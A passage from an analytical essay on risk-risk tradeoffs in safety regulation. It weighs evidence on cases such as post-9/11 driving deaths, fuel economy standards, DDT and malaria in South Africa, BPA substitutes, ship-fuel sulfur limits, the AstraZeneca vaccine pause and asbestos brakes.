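In the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is far more dangerous per mile than flying with a commercial airline. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the same months of the previous five years. He estimated about 350 additional road deaths, more than the 246 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), he extended the count to twelve months and estimated about 1,500.

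A five-year average is a rough guide to how many road deaths would have occurred without the attacks, since weather, the economy and long-term trends also affect the number. The economists Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon controlled for such factors in *Driving Fatalities after 9/11* (2009) and reached a higher estimate. They attributed 327 deaths a month in late 2001 to the attacks, and as many as 2,300 in total as the effect faded.

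The higher estimate is hard to explain by additional driving alone. About 3,500 people a month were dying on American roads, so 327 deaths is an increase of about 9%, but Gigerenzer's figures show total driving up by only about 3%. Long trips by tired drivers on unfamiliar roads may be unusually dangerous. In *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009), Su and colleagues proposed another cause, that stress made people drive worse. They found that road deaths rose mainly in the Northeast, near the attacks, where citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs also rose. If they are right, some of these deaths were not caused by people avoiding airplanes.

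*The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) estimates the effect of a security rule separately from that of public fear after the attacks. Congress had required airports to screen all checked bags by the end of 2002. Because airports began at different times, the economists could compare those that had started with those that had not. Screening reduced the number of passengers by about 6%, and by about 9% at the 50 busiest airports. Assuming that some of the people who stopped flying drove instead, the economists calculated that screening led to about 129 additional road deaths in the last three months of 2002.

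The economists measured the drop in passengers but inferred the 129 deaths from it, because they could not observe who drove and who stayed home. They also did not estimate how many attacks the screening prevented, so their result covers the countervailing risk but not the target risk. Regulators can still use the result, because it suggests that faster screening would save lives on the road without making airplanes less secure.

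### Child seats on aircraft

In the United States, a child under two may fly on a parent's lap without a ticket. Adults cannot hold on to a child in a crash, and after several deaths the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that every child have a restraint. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, began to consider such a rule in 1998. Parents would have had to buy another seat, and some might have driven instead.

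*Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling on Commercial Airplanes* (Newman, Johnston and Grossman, 2003) compared the deaths a child-seat mandate would prevent on planes with the road deaths it would add if some families drove instead. It estimated that a mandate would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year, because few children die in airline crashes and some of those crashes are not survivable in any seat. Additional road deaths would cancel that gain if about 5% to 10% of families switched to driving. This threshold varied with the length of the trip, the type of driver and how well the seats worked, but was unlikely to exceed 15%.

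With this method, a regulator does not need to forecast how many families would switch, only to judge whether the share is likely to be above or below the threshold. Lower fares for infants would make switching less likely, so the researchers concluded that a mandate could still save lives if families got the seats cheaply.

In August 2005 the FAA dropped its proposal to require child seats on planes, reasoning that families who had to buy another ticket might drive instead. It still recommended the seats. The NTSB disagreed with this reasoning, arguing that past declines in air travel showed no clear link to road deaths. The increase in road deaths after the September 11 attacks is some evidence against the NTSB, but those travelers were afraid, and families facing a higher fare may behave differently. They may also cancel the trip instead of driving. Nobody has measured what share of families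 would switch to driving under a mandate, so the case against one is plausible but unproven.

The rule would also be expensive, even if no family switched. Each additional dollar per round trip would add about $6.4 million to the cost of preventing one death. At $200 for a seat, that cost would be nearly $1.3 billion, and most regulators would reject the rule for that reason alone.

### Fuel economy standards

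Since the late 1970s, the United States has required each carmaker's new vehicles to average a minimum number of miles per gallon. A carmaker can comply by improving its engines or by selling lighter cars, which protect their occupants less in many crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards, is also responsible for preventing road deaths.

In the 1992 case, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, challenged NHTSA's refusal to relax the 27.5-mile-per-gallon standard for 1990 cars. Judge Williams faulted the agency for avoiding the safety question and wrote that if the government prices people out of large, safe cars, it owes them "reasonable candor". The court did not decide whether the standard had killed anyone. It sent the matter back to NHTSA, which kept the standard and explained its decision more fully. The same court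 accepted that explanation in 1995.

*Effectiveness and Impact of Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Standards* (National Research Council, 2002) estimated that the smaller, lighter vehicles introduced in the late 1970s and early 1980s had led to between 1,300 and 2,600 additional deaths in 1993. The standards caused only part of the change in vehicles, because gasoline was expensive in those years and buyers wanted smaller cars anyway, but people often cite the whole estimate as the standards' death toll. Two members of the report's committee dissented, arguing that the evidence was too weak to support any such figure.

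The dispute is mainly about collisions between two vehicles, in which a heavier vehicle protects its own occupants but endangers those in the other. If every vehicle gets lighter, each driver loses some protection but also faces less dangerous traffic, so total deaths may rise or fall. If only some vehicles get lighter, collisions between vehicles of unequal weight become more common. The effect of a standard therefore depends on both the average weight of vehicles and how widely their weights differ.

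In *Fuel Economy and Safety* (2013), Mark Jacobsen estimated that raising fuel economy standards by one mile per gallon would cause 149 additional deaths a year, after accounting for safer drivers' tendency to choose certain types of vehicle. The increase was caused by having separate standards for cars and for light trucks, a category that includes most SUVs. With a single standard for both, he found almost no change in deaths.

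In *The Effect of Fuel Economy Standards on Vehicle Weight Dispersion and Accident Fatalities* (2017), Bento, Gillingham and Roth found instead that the standards had, on balance, reduced deaths. They estimated how the standards had changed the whole range of vehicle weights, not only the average. The standards had made weights more unequal, which increased deaths, but had also lowered the average, which reduced deaths by more. Their estimate is also uncertain, because they had to infer what carmakers would have built without the rules. But their result and Jacobsen's make it hard to treat the 2002 figure as a general fact about fuel economy.

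Since the 2011 model year, NHTSA has based each vehicle's fuel-economy target on its footprint, the area between its four wheels. A larger car gets an easier target, so a carmaker gains little by selling smaller ones. This weakens the original safety objection, although carmakers can still reduce a vehicle's weight without changing its footprint.

Opponents of strict standards now rely more on a different argument, that the standards make new cars more expensive and so lead people to keep older, less safe cars for longer. In 2018, during President Trump's first term, NHTSA and EPA proposed to freeze the standards and said this would prevent up to 12,700 deaths. In *Flawed Analyses of U.S. Auto Fuel Economy Standards* (2018), Bento and ten other economists, including Gillingham and Jacobsen, criticized the calculation. The government's model predicted that cheaper new cars would reduce the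 total number of cars on the road, when lower prices should increase it. As a result, the model also predicted fewer crashes. In the final 2020 rule, which let the standards rise slowly, the agencies' estimate had fallen to about 3,300 deaths prevented over the lifetimes of the vehicles covered.

The Biden administration tightened the standards again in 2024, to an average of about 50 miles per gallon by the 2031 model year. In 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing them to zero, and that December NHTSA proposed lowering the 2031 target to about 34.5 miles per gallon. The agency again argues that this would improve safety because cheaper new cars would replace older, more dangerous ones. The effect is plausible, but its size depends on how much of the savings carmakers would pass on to buyers and how many owners would then replace an old car sooner.

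## Cases in which a rule removed a protection or brought in a harmful substitute

Drivers can choose whether to keep an old car, but people have less say when officials withdraw an insecticide or a vaccine that was protecting them, or when a manufacturer replaces a restricted chemical with a similar one that nobody has studied properly. In several well-known cases, something else changed at the same time, so it is hard to say how much harm the rule caused.

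### DDT and malaria in South Africa

South Africa began spraying DDT inside houses in 1946 to kill the mosquitoes that spread malaria. In 1996 two provinces, KwaZulu-Natal and Mpumalanga, replaced DDT with pyrethroids, a newer class of insecticide. *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010* (Moonasar, Nuthulaganti and colleagues, 2012) attributes the change to public dislike of DDT. Residents worried about the environment and associated DDT with bedbugs, and some replastered the sprayed walls or kept the spray teams out. The replacement pyrethroid seemed equally effective at the time.

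Malaria then surged. KwaZulu-Natal had about 600 cases in 1991–1992 (Duffy and Mutabingwa, 2005, *Rolling Back a Malaria Epidemic in South Africa*) and 41,786 cases and 340 deaths in 2000. The province went back to DDT in March 2000, and in 2010 it recorded 380 cases and 5 deaths. Critics of environmental rules often tell the story this way, as if the choice of insecticide explained both the rise and the fall.

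Resistance to pyrethroids explains part of the rise in malaria cases. *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that earlier spraying had apparently eradicated, reappeared in the province, and researchers found that up to half of those tested could survive a pyrethroid. DDT killed all of them. *Indoor collections of the Anopheles funestus group* links a sevenfold increase in cases since 1994 mainly to the return of this mosquito.

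But the standard malaria drug was failing too. In a trial at a KwaZulu-Natal clinic in 2000, it cured only 11 of 98 patients, and after treatment more than half carried the form of the parasite that infects mosquitoes. *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden* (Barnes, Durrheim and colleagues, 2005) dates the start of the epidemic to 1995, a year before the province gave up DDT. The Mail & Guardian reported that cases had already reached 11,223 by 1997. Mpumalanga's cases had also been rising since the late 1980s, and floods made the 2000 season there worse, according to *Changes in malaria morbidity and mortality in Mpumalanga Province, South Africa*.

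Craig, Kleinschmidt and colleagues (2004), in *Exploring 30 years of malaria case data in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa*, found that the number of malaria cases in a season was associated with drug resistance and the spread of HIV. This is weak evidence about causes, because they had only 10 or 11 seasons of data for each comparison, and almost anything that got steadily worse in those years would correlate with malaria cases.

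The recovery is just as hard to attribute. Malaria in KwaZulu-Natal peaks from January to May. DDT returned partway through the 2000 season. Spraying then began across the border in southern Mozambique, and in January 2001 clinics switched to a new combination drug, which cured 97 of 98 patients in a later trial. The first full season with DDT was therefore also the first with the new drug. At four clinics and hospitals in the worst-affected area, malaria deaths fell by 89% from 2000 to 2001, and Barnes and colleagues write that the two contributions "cannot be accurately apportioned".

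According to their paper, a similar combination drug reduced infections by 47% within a year on the border between Thailand and Myanmar, without any change in mosquito control, so the drug alone probably did not produce the whole decline in South Africa. But they also report that at least 40% of homesteads in the area had painted or cement-plastered walls, which DDT stains, and these were still sprayed with pyrethroids. Giving up DDT probably made the epidemic worse, but nobody can say how many deaths it added.

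South Africa could reverse its decision within four years because DDT was still legal for malaria control. The Stockholm Convention, which has restricted DDT since 2004, also allows its use for disease control. This counts against the common claim that a worldwide ban on DDT caused millions of malaria deaths, although some countries may have had trouble getting DDT.

The World Health Organization still permits DDT but discourages it. WHO (2025) calls it "a last resort, not a first choice" in the August 2025 edition of its malaria guidelines, because countries can now choose from several other classes of insecticide. A newer edition has since replaced that one, and its summary of changes does not mention indoor spraying. The members of the Stockholm Convention have concluded that some countries may still need DDT "only in very specific settings", and will review the question in 2027.

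Worldwide use of DDT fell by 94% between 2008 and 2023, and by then only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe still sprayed it, according to *DDT*, by van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues. The newest insecticides cost two to four times as much, which raises the total cost of protecting a person by 16% to 24%. South Africa pays for its spraying without foreign aid and says it will stop using DDT when it can afford to. Continuing to use DDT also carries risks, as WHO found exposures in some areas above the level of potential concern for unborn children, breastfed infants and spray workers.

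### Bisphenol A and its chemical relatives

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used to make hard, clear plastic and the lacquer inside food cans. Small amounts pass into food, and in the body BPA can act like the hormone estrogen. The EU banned it from babies' bottles in 2011 and from shop receipts in 2020, and many companies elsewhere dropped it under public pressure. They often replaced it with bisphenol S (BPS) and bisphenol F (BPF), which have a very similar structure, and could then label their products "BPA-free".

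*Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed 32 studies and found that most showed BPS and BPF, two substitutes for BPA, acting on hormones in the same way as BPA and with similar strength. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* puts the average estrogenic potency of BPF at 1.07 times that of BPA and the average for BPS at 0.32 times, so only BPS is an improvement by this measure. It also cites American tests that found BPA in 96% of urine samples, BPS in 89% and BPF in 67%, so the substitutes have added to people's exposure without ending their exposure to BPA.

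Of the 32 studies, 25 used only cells or other laboratory preparations. They suggest that the substitutes could disrupt hormones, but they cannot show how many people, if any, the switch has harmed. The evidence has improved slowly. *Neuroendocrine Disruption of Reproduction by Bisphenols and Phthalates*, a 2026 review, still describes the substitutes as much less studied than BPA and warns against assuming they are safer.

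Scientists also disagree about how harmful BPA is. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut the amount it considers safe to consume each day by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, based on effects on the immune system of mice. Germany's federal risk assessment institute, BfR, considers EFSA's method inappropriate and derived a limit of 200 nanograms. The EU's medicines agency, EMA, also disagreed with EFSA's approach. BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* estimates, mostly from 2015 data, that adults take in 130 to 410 nanograms per kilogram a day. That is roughly 650 to 2,000 times EFSA's limit, but at most about twice BfR's. If BfR is right, removing BPA brings a much smaller benefit than if EFSA is right, and even a mildly harmful substitute could cancel it.

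The EU's latest ban, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024), prohibits BPA in cans, bottles, kitchenware and other materials that touch food. It also prohibits any other bisphenol that the EU has classified in the most serious categories for causing cancer, mutations, reproductive harm or hormone disruption, which is meant to prevent another harmful substitution. This includes BPS, which is already classified as toxic to reproduction.

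However, the EU classifies these chemicals one at a time, so a manufacturer can still switch to a bisphenol that has not yet been assessed. Ingredients Network, a trade publication, reported that the ban initially covered only two bisphenols besides BPA, one of which is not thought to be present in food packaging. A ban on the whole family would have closed this gap, but it would also have removed any bisphenols that turn out to be harmless. Researchers have only partial data on the hormonal effects of many bisphenols, according to *An Integrated Approach Combining Regulatory Tests in tg(cyp19a1b:GFP) Zebrafish Embryos*.

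The Commission also considered what protection BPA provides. It exempted the plastic membranes that filter bacteria and viruses out of food, because no alternative works at commercial scale. Most products had to comply by July 20, 2026, but manufacturers of packaging for preserved fruit, vegetables and fish have until January 2028 to test new linings, because food can spoil if a lining fails. Companies may apply for exemptions for other hazardous bisphenols, and EFSA's *Bisphenol A and other bisphenols* says the agency will specify by January 2027 what evidence they must submit.

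### Refrigerants, ozone and the climate

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were introduced as a safety measure. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. Around 1930, chemists at General Motors developed CFCs, which are neither toxic nor flammable. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

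Manufacturers eventually replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, long the standard coolant in car air conditioners, warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Guus Velders and colleagues calculated in 2009 that without new limits, HFC emissions could be equivalent to 9% to 19% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 2050.

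Replacing CFCs with HFCs protected the ozone layer and also greatly benefited the climate, compared with continuing to use CFCs. The CFC that HFC-134a replaced causes about seven times as much warming per kilogram. People who cite HFCs as a substitute that made the climate worse are comparing them with using no refrigerant at all. *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (Velders et al., 2007) estimated that by 2010 the protocol was preventing emissions equivalent to about 10 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year. That is five or six times the reduction that the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding climate targets, aimed for in its first period.

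HFCs were still a problem because demand for air conditioning was growing quickly, and less harmful coolants were becoming available. In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Montreal Protocol to cut HFC production and use by 80% to 85% over about three decades. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment of the ozone layer estimated that the Kigali Amendment would avoid 0.3°C to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

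Many new cars use a refrigerant that warms the climate very little but breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid, which stays in water for a very long time and has uncertain effects at low concentrations. Members of the Montreal Protocol can address such problems at their annual meetings, and they have tightened or extended the treaty many times. They also allowed asthma inhalers to contain CFCs until manufacturers had developed substitutes.

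### Sulfur in ship fuel

On January 1, 2020, the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, lowered the limit on sulfur in most ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%. Sulfur from ships forms fine particles that damage the heart and lungs. In *Cleaner fuels for ships provide public health benefits with climate tradeoffs* (2018), Mikhail Sofiev and colleagues estimated that without the new limit, pollution from ships would cause about 400,000 early deaths in 2020. They expected the limit to prevent roughly 137,000 of these deaths and more than seven million cases of childhood asthma.

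After the limit on sulfur in ship fuel took effect, high-sulfur fuel quickly fell from nearly all of the fuel sold to ships in Singapore to less than 35%, according to *Lightning declines over shipping lanes following regulation of fuel sulfur emissions* (2024). Ships can still burn high-sulfur fuel if they have scrubbers, which wash the sulfur out of the exhaust. Many scrubbers then discharge acidic water into the sea, so the rule has moved some of the pollution from the air to the ocean.

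Sulfur particles from ship exhaust also cooled the planet by reflecting sunlight and making clouds brighter. The effect is visible in satellite images as ship tracks, the lines of bright cloud that form behind ships. Yuan, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Global Reduction in Ship-tracks from Sulfur Regulations for Shipping Fuel*, found fewer tracks in 2020 than in any other recent year, though the pandemic had also reduced shipping. Lightning over the busiest lanes near Singapore also declined and stayed lower through 2023, which suggests that the cleaner fuel had changed the clouds there.

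Climate scientists measure the lost cooling as the additional energy that the Earth absorbs, in watts per square meter. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air since 1750 accounts for a little over 2 watts. Yuan and colleagues first put the effect of the fuel rule on clouds at between 0.02 and 0.22. Later estimates vary even more:

| Estimate | Added energy (watts per square meter) |
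|---|---|
| Skeie and colleagues (2024), several climate models | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Gettelman and colleagues (2024), climate model | 0.12 |
| Jordan and Henry (2024), climate model | about 0.14 |
| Yuan and colleagues (2024), satellite data and a model, over the oceans | about 0.2 |
| Hansen and colleagues (2025), satellite measurements of absorbed sunlight | about 0.5 |

In most climate models, the additional warming during the 2020s is about 0.05°C, equivalent to bringing global warming forward by two or three years. A 2025 analysis by Duncan Watson-Parris and colleagues found that a change of this size is too small to distinguish from natural variation. James Hansen, a former NASA climate scientist, thinks the models underestimate how strongly particles affect clouds. His higher estimate is hard to confirm because clouds over the oceans also change as the water warms, and satellites measure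 only the combined effect.

A crude comparison suggests that the rule prevents more deaths than the added warming causes. In 2014 WHO projected that climate change would cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. If those deaths resulted from about 1.5°C of warming and rose in proportion to temperature, 0.05°C would cause about 8,000 deaths a year, and 0.2°C about 33,000. Both are well below the 137,000 that Sofiev and colleagues expected the rule to prevent. WHO counted only a few causes, such as heat, malaria and undernutrition, so the actual toll of the warming is probably higher, but it would have to be several times higher to exceed the deaths prevented. The lost cooling has also increased interest in cooling the planet deliberately.

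### Pausing the AstraZeneca vaccine

In March 2021, doctors in several European countries reported rare blood clots in people who had recently received AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) knew of 30 cases among about 5 million recipients, which it said was no more than expected in the general population. Both EMA and WHO recommended continuing vaccination. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* reports that 17 EU countries had nevertheless suspended the vaccine by March 16. EMA declared it safe on March 18, and most of those countries resumed using it within about a week.

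The suspicion was partly correct. In April EMA concluded that the vaccine could cause an unusual combination of clots and low blood platelets. By late March it had received reports of 18 deaths among about 25 million people vaccinated in Europe, including Britain. Later data showed that the danger was greater for younger adults. EMA had missed the problem in its first comparison because it counted all clots together, and common clots outnumbered the unusual ones.

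*Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic* proposes judging a pause in vaccination partly by how many people have to wait and how likely they are to die in the meantime. Suppose that a million 70-year-olds each have a one in 50,000 chance of dying of Covid-19 in a given week, and that vaccination removes 80% of this risk. A week's delay then leads to 16 more deaths, while fewer than one death from clots was reported per million people vaccinated. For people in their twenties, whose risk of dying of Covid-19 was at least a hundred times lower, the same delay leads to fewer than 0.2 more deaths per million, so the clots may be the greater danger. This is a reason to prefer age limits, which many governments later adopted, to a pause for everyone.

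Davide Faranda and colleagues modeled the pauses in France and Italy in *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2* (2021). They found that stopping the vaccine would cause far more deaths from Covid-19 than it would prevent from clots, even under the worst assumptions about side effects. They called their figures rough estimates. The actual harm from a short pause also depends on how quickly clinics used the doses they had held back and whether they could offer another vaccine.

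The pauses may have done more harm by reducing trust. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* cites a YouGov poll of about 8,000 people, conducted from March 12 to 18. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, more people considered the vaccine unsafe than safe, which earlier polls had not found. But respondents had also heard about the clots, and the poll cannot separate the effect of that news from that of the pauses. People might have lost more trust if governments had dismissed the reports in March and confirmed them in April. Denmark stopped using the vaccine altogether and still reached one of the highest vaccination rates in Europe.

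### How strict drug approval should be

Every year, drug regulators decide whether to withhold new treatments from patients until there is better evidence. The most famous success of this caution came in the early 1960s, when Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without more data. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children in countries that had approved it. Patients who die waiting for a useful drug attract much less attention than these children did.

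Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how strict the FDA should be if it wanted to minimize the total harm from both kinds of mistake. In simplified form, the expected harm is

p × α × A + (1 − p) × β × R

Here p is the probability that a drug does not work, α is the chance that a useless drug passes its trial, and β is the chance that an effective one fails. A is the harm from approving a useless drug, and R is the harm from rejecting an effective one. In a trial of a given size, lowering α raises β. The usual standard sets α at 2.5% for every disease, although R is much larger when patients are dying and have no other treatment.

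*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* used American data on the burden of each disease to estimate these harms. In the working-paper version, the best α for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%, about eleven times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which kills a much smaller share of patients, the best α was below 2.5%, so the usual standard was too lenient.

Suppose 100 useless drugs and 100 effective ones each go through a trial that has an 80% chance of detecting an effective drug when α is 2.5%. At that α, two or three useless drugs pass and 20 effective ones fail. With α at 27.9%, about 28 useless drugs pass, but only one or two effective ones fail. The higher α gives patients about 19 more effective drugs and 25 more useless ones. Someone with pancreatic cancer might well accept that tradeoff, but someone with a mild illness and several good treatments probably should not.

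The exact thresholds depend on uncertain estimates of p, A and R, so the case for varying the standard with the severity of the disease is stronger than the case for any particular number. A much looser standard could weaken companies' incentive to develop drugs that work, because more ineffective drugs would reach the market. The FDA has shown some flexibility since 1992 by approving some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, and requiring companies to confirm the benefit afterwards.

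### Which rules did more good than harm

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success, because it reduced both the risk it targeted and warming, the harm that people blame on its substitutes. The limit on sulfur in ship fuel has probably also done more good than harm. That judgment relies on models for both the deaths avoided and the deaths caused, but only a very high estimate of the damage from warming would reverse it.

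South Africa's decision to stop using DDT in 1996 probably did more harm than good, because it left KwaZulu-Natal without an insecticide that could kill the malaria mosquito that returned there. The size of the harm remains disputed because a malaria drug was also failing. Pausing the AstraZeneca vaccine was probably a mistake for older people and a reasonable precaution for the young. A single approval standard for all drugs similarly ignores differences in risk, and it causes the most deaths where a disease is deadly and has no good treatment.

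The restrictions on BPA remain disputed. EFSA and BfR set safe limits for BPA that differ by a factor of 1,000, and nobody has measured how much harm its substitutes do to people.

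## Telling a real tradeoff from a claimed one

Companies have an obvious reason to claim that a restriction on their products will backfire, because the claim lets them oppose a safety rule on safety grounds. Wiener himself granted that some of these claims are exaggerated.

John Graham, Wiener's co-author, used to make the exaggerated claim that regulation was responsible for the "statistical murder" of 60,000 Americans a year. He and Tammy Tengs had calculated how many more lives the country could save by moving money from expensive safety measures to cheap ones. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, objected that nothing in that work supported the charge. Better spending might have saved the 60,000 people, which Wiener would call triage, but regulation had not killed them. The government had never even adopted many of the measures in the calculation.

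Officials have the opposite incentive, to play down tradeoffs. *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (Lofstedt and Schlag, 2016) quotes a senior Swedish civil servant who understood the concept but would still do everything to pass a minister's chemical ban, "whether it is completely sensible or not". When Sweden's environment ministry analyzed its 2013 chemicals bill, it predicted better health and more innovation but did not discuss the hazards of substitutes. An analyst therefore has to test both a company's claim that a rule will backfire and an agency's assurance that it won't.

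### The 2008 exchange

The most direct argument over the evidence appeared in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2008. It began with *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, in which Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner reviewed cases that other writers had presented as tradeoffs. For each case they asked why the government had acted, why its measure had created a new risk, how it could have avoided that risk, and whether the case was a good example.

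They accepted only a few of the cases as real tradeoffs. In many of the others, a safer alternative had been available when the government acted, and in some the side effect had never occurred. They rejected the claim that banning asbestos brakes would cause more road deaths, because they saw too little evidence for it. They also called the danger to workers who clean up toxic waste sites hypothetical, because nobody had collected statistics on deaths and injuries in that work.

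Graham and Wiener (2008) answered in a comment under the same title. They objected to how the critics had chosen and classified their cases, and argued that the critics' own data showed many tradeoffs "worthy of policy attention". On brakes, they said the critics had overlooked the longer discussion in *Risk vs. Risk* and a federal court's detailed treatment of the question. Hansen and Tickner (2008) responded in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective*. Graham and Wiener continued to defend their examples in a rejoinder, *Empirical evidence for risk-risk tradeoffs*, which closed the exchange.

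Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a tradeoff. The critics' sources include a study of car mechanics in California, where manufacturers had replaced chlorinated solvents in brake cleaners with n-hexane, partly because of environmental rules. Some mechanics who used the new cleaners developed nerve damage. Water-based cleaners were also available, and regulators could have steered garages towards them. The case counts as a tradeoff under Graham and Wiener's definition, because the rules increased a risk, but not under a definition limited to unavoidable conflicts. The critics' finding that safer alternatives often existed therefore shows that many countervailing risks were avoidable, but it doesn't show that they were imaginary.

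The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Hansen and his co-authors concluded that good decisions "should always consider and attempt to mitigate reasonable risk-risk tradeoffs", which is close to what Graham and Wiener had been asking for since 1995. They also thought regulators could have foreseen many of the side effects by looking for safer alternatives or consulting the people affected. They disagreed with Graham and Wiener about how common real tradeoffs are and denied that tradeoffs are a reason to reject the precautionary principle.

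### How often a precaution is a false alarm

The same three critics, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, had already examined a related complaint, that precaution leads governments to regulate harmless things. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), they gathered 88 alleged cases from the literature and interviews. They counted a case as a *regulatory false positive* only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later science showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist.

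Only four cases met both conditions:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant additional corn because it wrongly expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976 the US government began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required cancer warnings on saccharin.
- The US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow the irradiation of food, which kills harmful bacteria.

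About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. In most of the rest, governments had never acted, critics had considered only one of several dangers, or the case was a risk-risk tradeoff. For example, the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine reduced vaccination in Britain, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout.

The result depends heavily on the second condition. Hansen and Tickner note in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If regulators restrict a harmless chemical, scientists may never be confident enough of its safety for the case to count. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the reviewers had called some risks "real" on weak grounds, such as by treating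 deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria would hide false positives even if there were many.

The 88 cases were critics' favorite examples, not a random sample of rules, so four out of 88 is also not the error rate of precautionary regulation. Excluding the unsettled cases leaves four false positives and roughly 29 real risks, which raises the share from about 5% to 12%, but this sample is no more representative. The review does show that critics of overregulation often choose poor examples.

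A false positive can still be a reasonable decision. When soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught swine flu in 1976, experts knew of no new flu strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. The vaccination program was to cost $135 million, while the 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine had prevented most of such a loss, a 4% chance of an epidemic would have been enough to justify the money. But the program caused some deaths, which is evidence against Talbot Page's view that false positives cost only money. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others thought distributing it would then take too long.

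Hansen and Tickner's chapter appeared in the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a pair of reports by the European Environment Agency. The first volume, published in 2001, consisted entirely of false negatives, cases in which governments had warnings of a danger and did not act. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary and received none they considered suitable. The reports document how long governments can ignore good evidence, but their editors chose cases that show this, so the reports cannot be used to estimate how often warnings are right. Lists of false alarms have the same selection problem.

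### Asbestos brakes

Asbestos is one of the false negatives in *Late Lessons*. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the harm its dust did in 1898, but Britain did not ban it completely until 1999. Asbestos causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs. It also resists heat, which made it useful in brakes.

In 1989 EPA banned nearly all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and prevent 202 deaths over 13 years, or 148 after discounting, which gives less weight to later deaths. Companies sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The court ruled that EPA had not properly considered measures short of a ban, as the law then required, or the dangers of substitute products.

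EPA's case was strongest for brakes and similar parts, which accounted for about 102 of the 148 deaths avoided, at a relatively low cost. The judges wrote that they would have been tempted to uphold this part of the rule if the companies had disputed only its cost. But EPA had not studied how substitute brakes would affect road safety, even though a researcher on a study it had commissioned expected additional skidding accidents to outweigh the health benefits. EPA also had not evaluated whether the substitute materials were toxic.

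The judges decided only that the evidence was credible enough for EPA to have to investigate it, though people sometimes cite the case as proof that asbestos brakes saved lives. The demand was reasonable because even a tiny effect on braking would have mattered. The ban on brakes and similar parts was expected to prevent about eight deaths a year, and more than 40,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. An increase in road deaths of one in 5,000 would have canceled the benefit.

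Carmakers moved from asbestos to other brake materials during the 1990s even though the court had overturned the ban. Federal standards required new cars to stop within set distances whatever their brakes were made of, so the main worry was replacement parts for older cars designed for asbestos brakes. Deaths per mile driven fell by almost half between 1990 and 2010, which makes a large increase from worse brakes unlikely. But airbags, seat belts and better roads were saving lives in the same years, and an increase of one in 5,000 would be too small to detect in such data. Hansen and his co-authors were right that the additional deaths were unproven, but a regulator should still have looked into them before acting, as Graham and Wiener argued.

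Since Congress changed the law in 2016, EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome adequate measure, but when weighing a ban it must consider whether feasible, safer substitutes will be available. In March 2024 it banned the continuing uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. The ban on replacement brakes took effect that November.

EPA gave the eight chlorine plants that still used asbestos in their equipment at least five years to convert, and some up to twelve, partly to protect the supply of chlorine for drinking water. The main alternatives use more PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals with their own hazards. Industry groups challenged the asbestos rule in the same appeals court that had overturned the first one. EPA said in June 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, then dropped that plan in July.

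### Cholera in Peru

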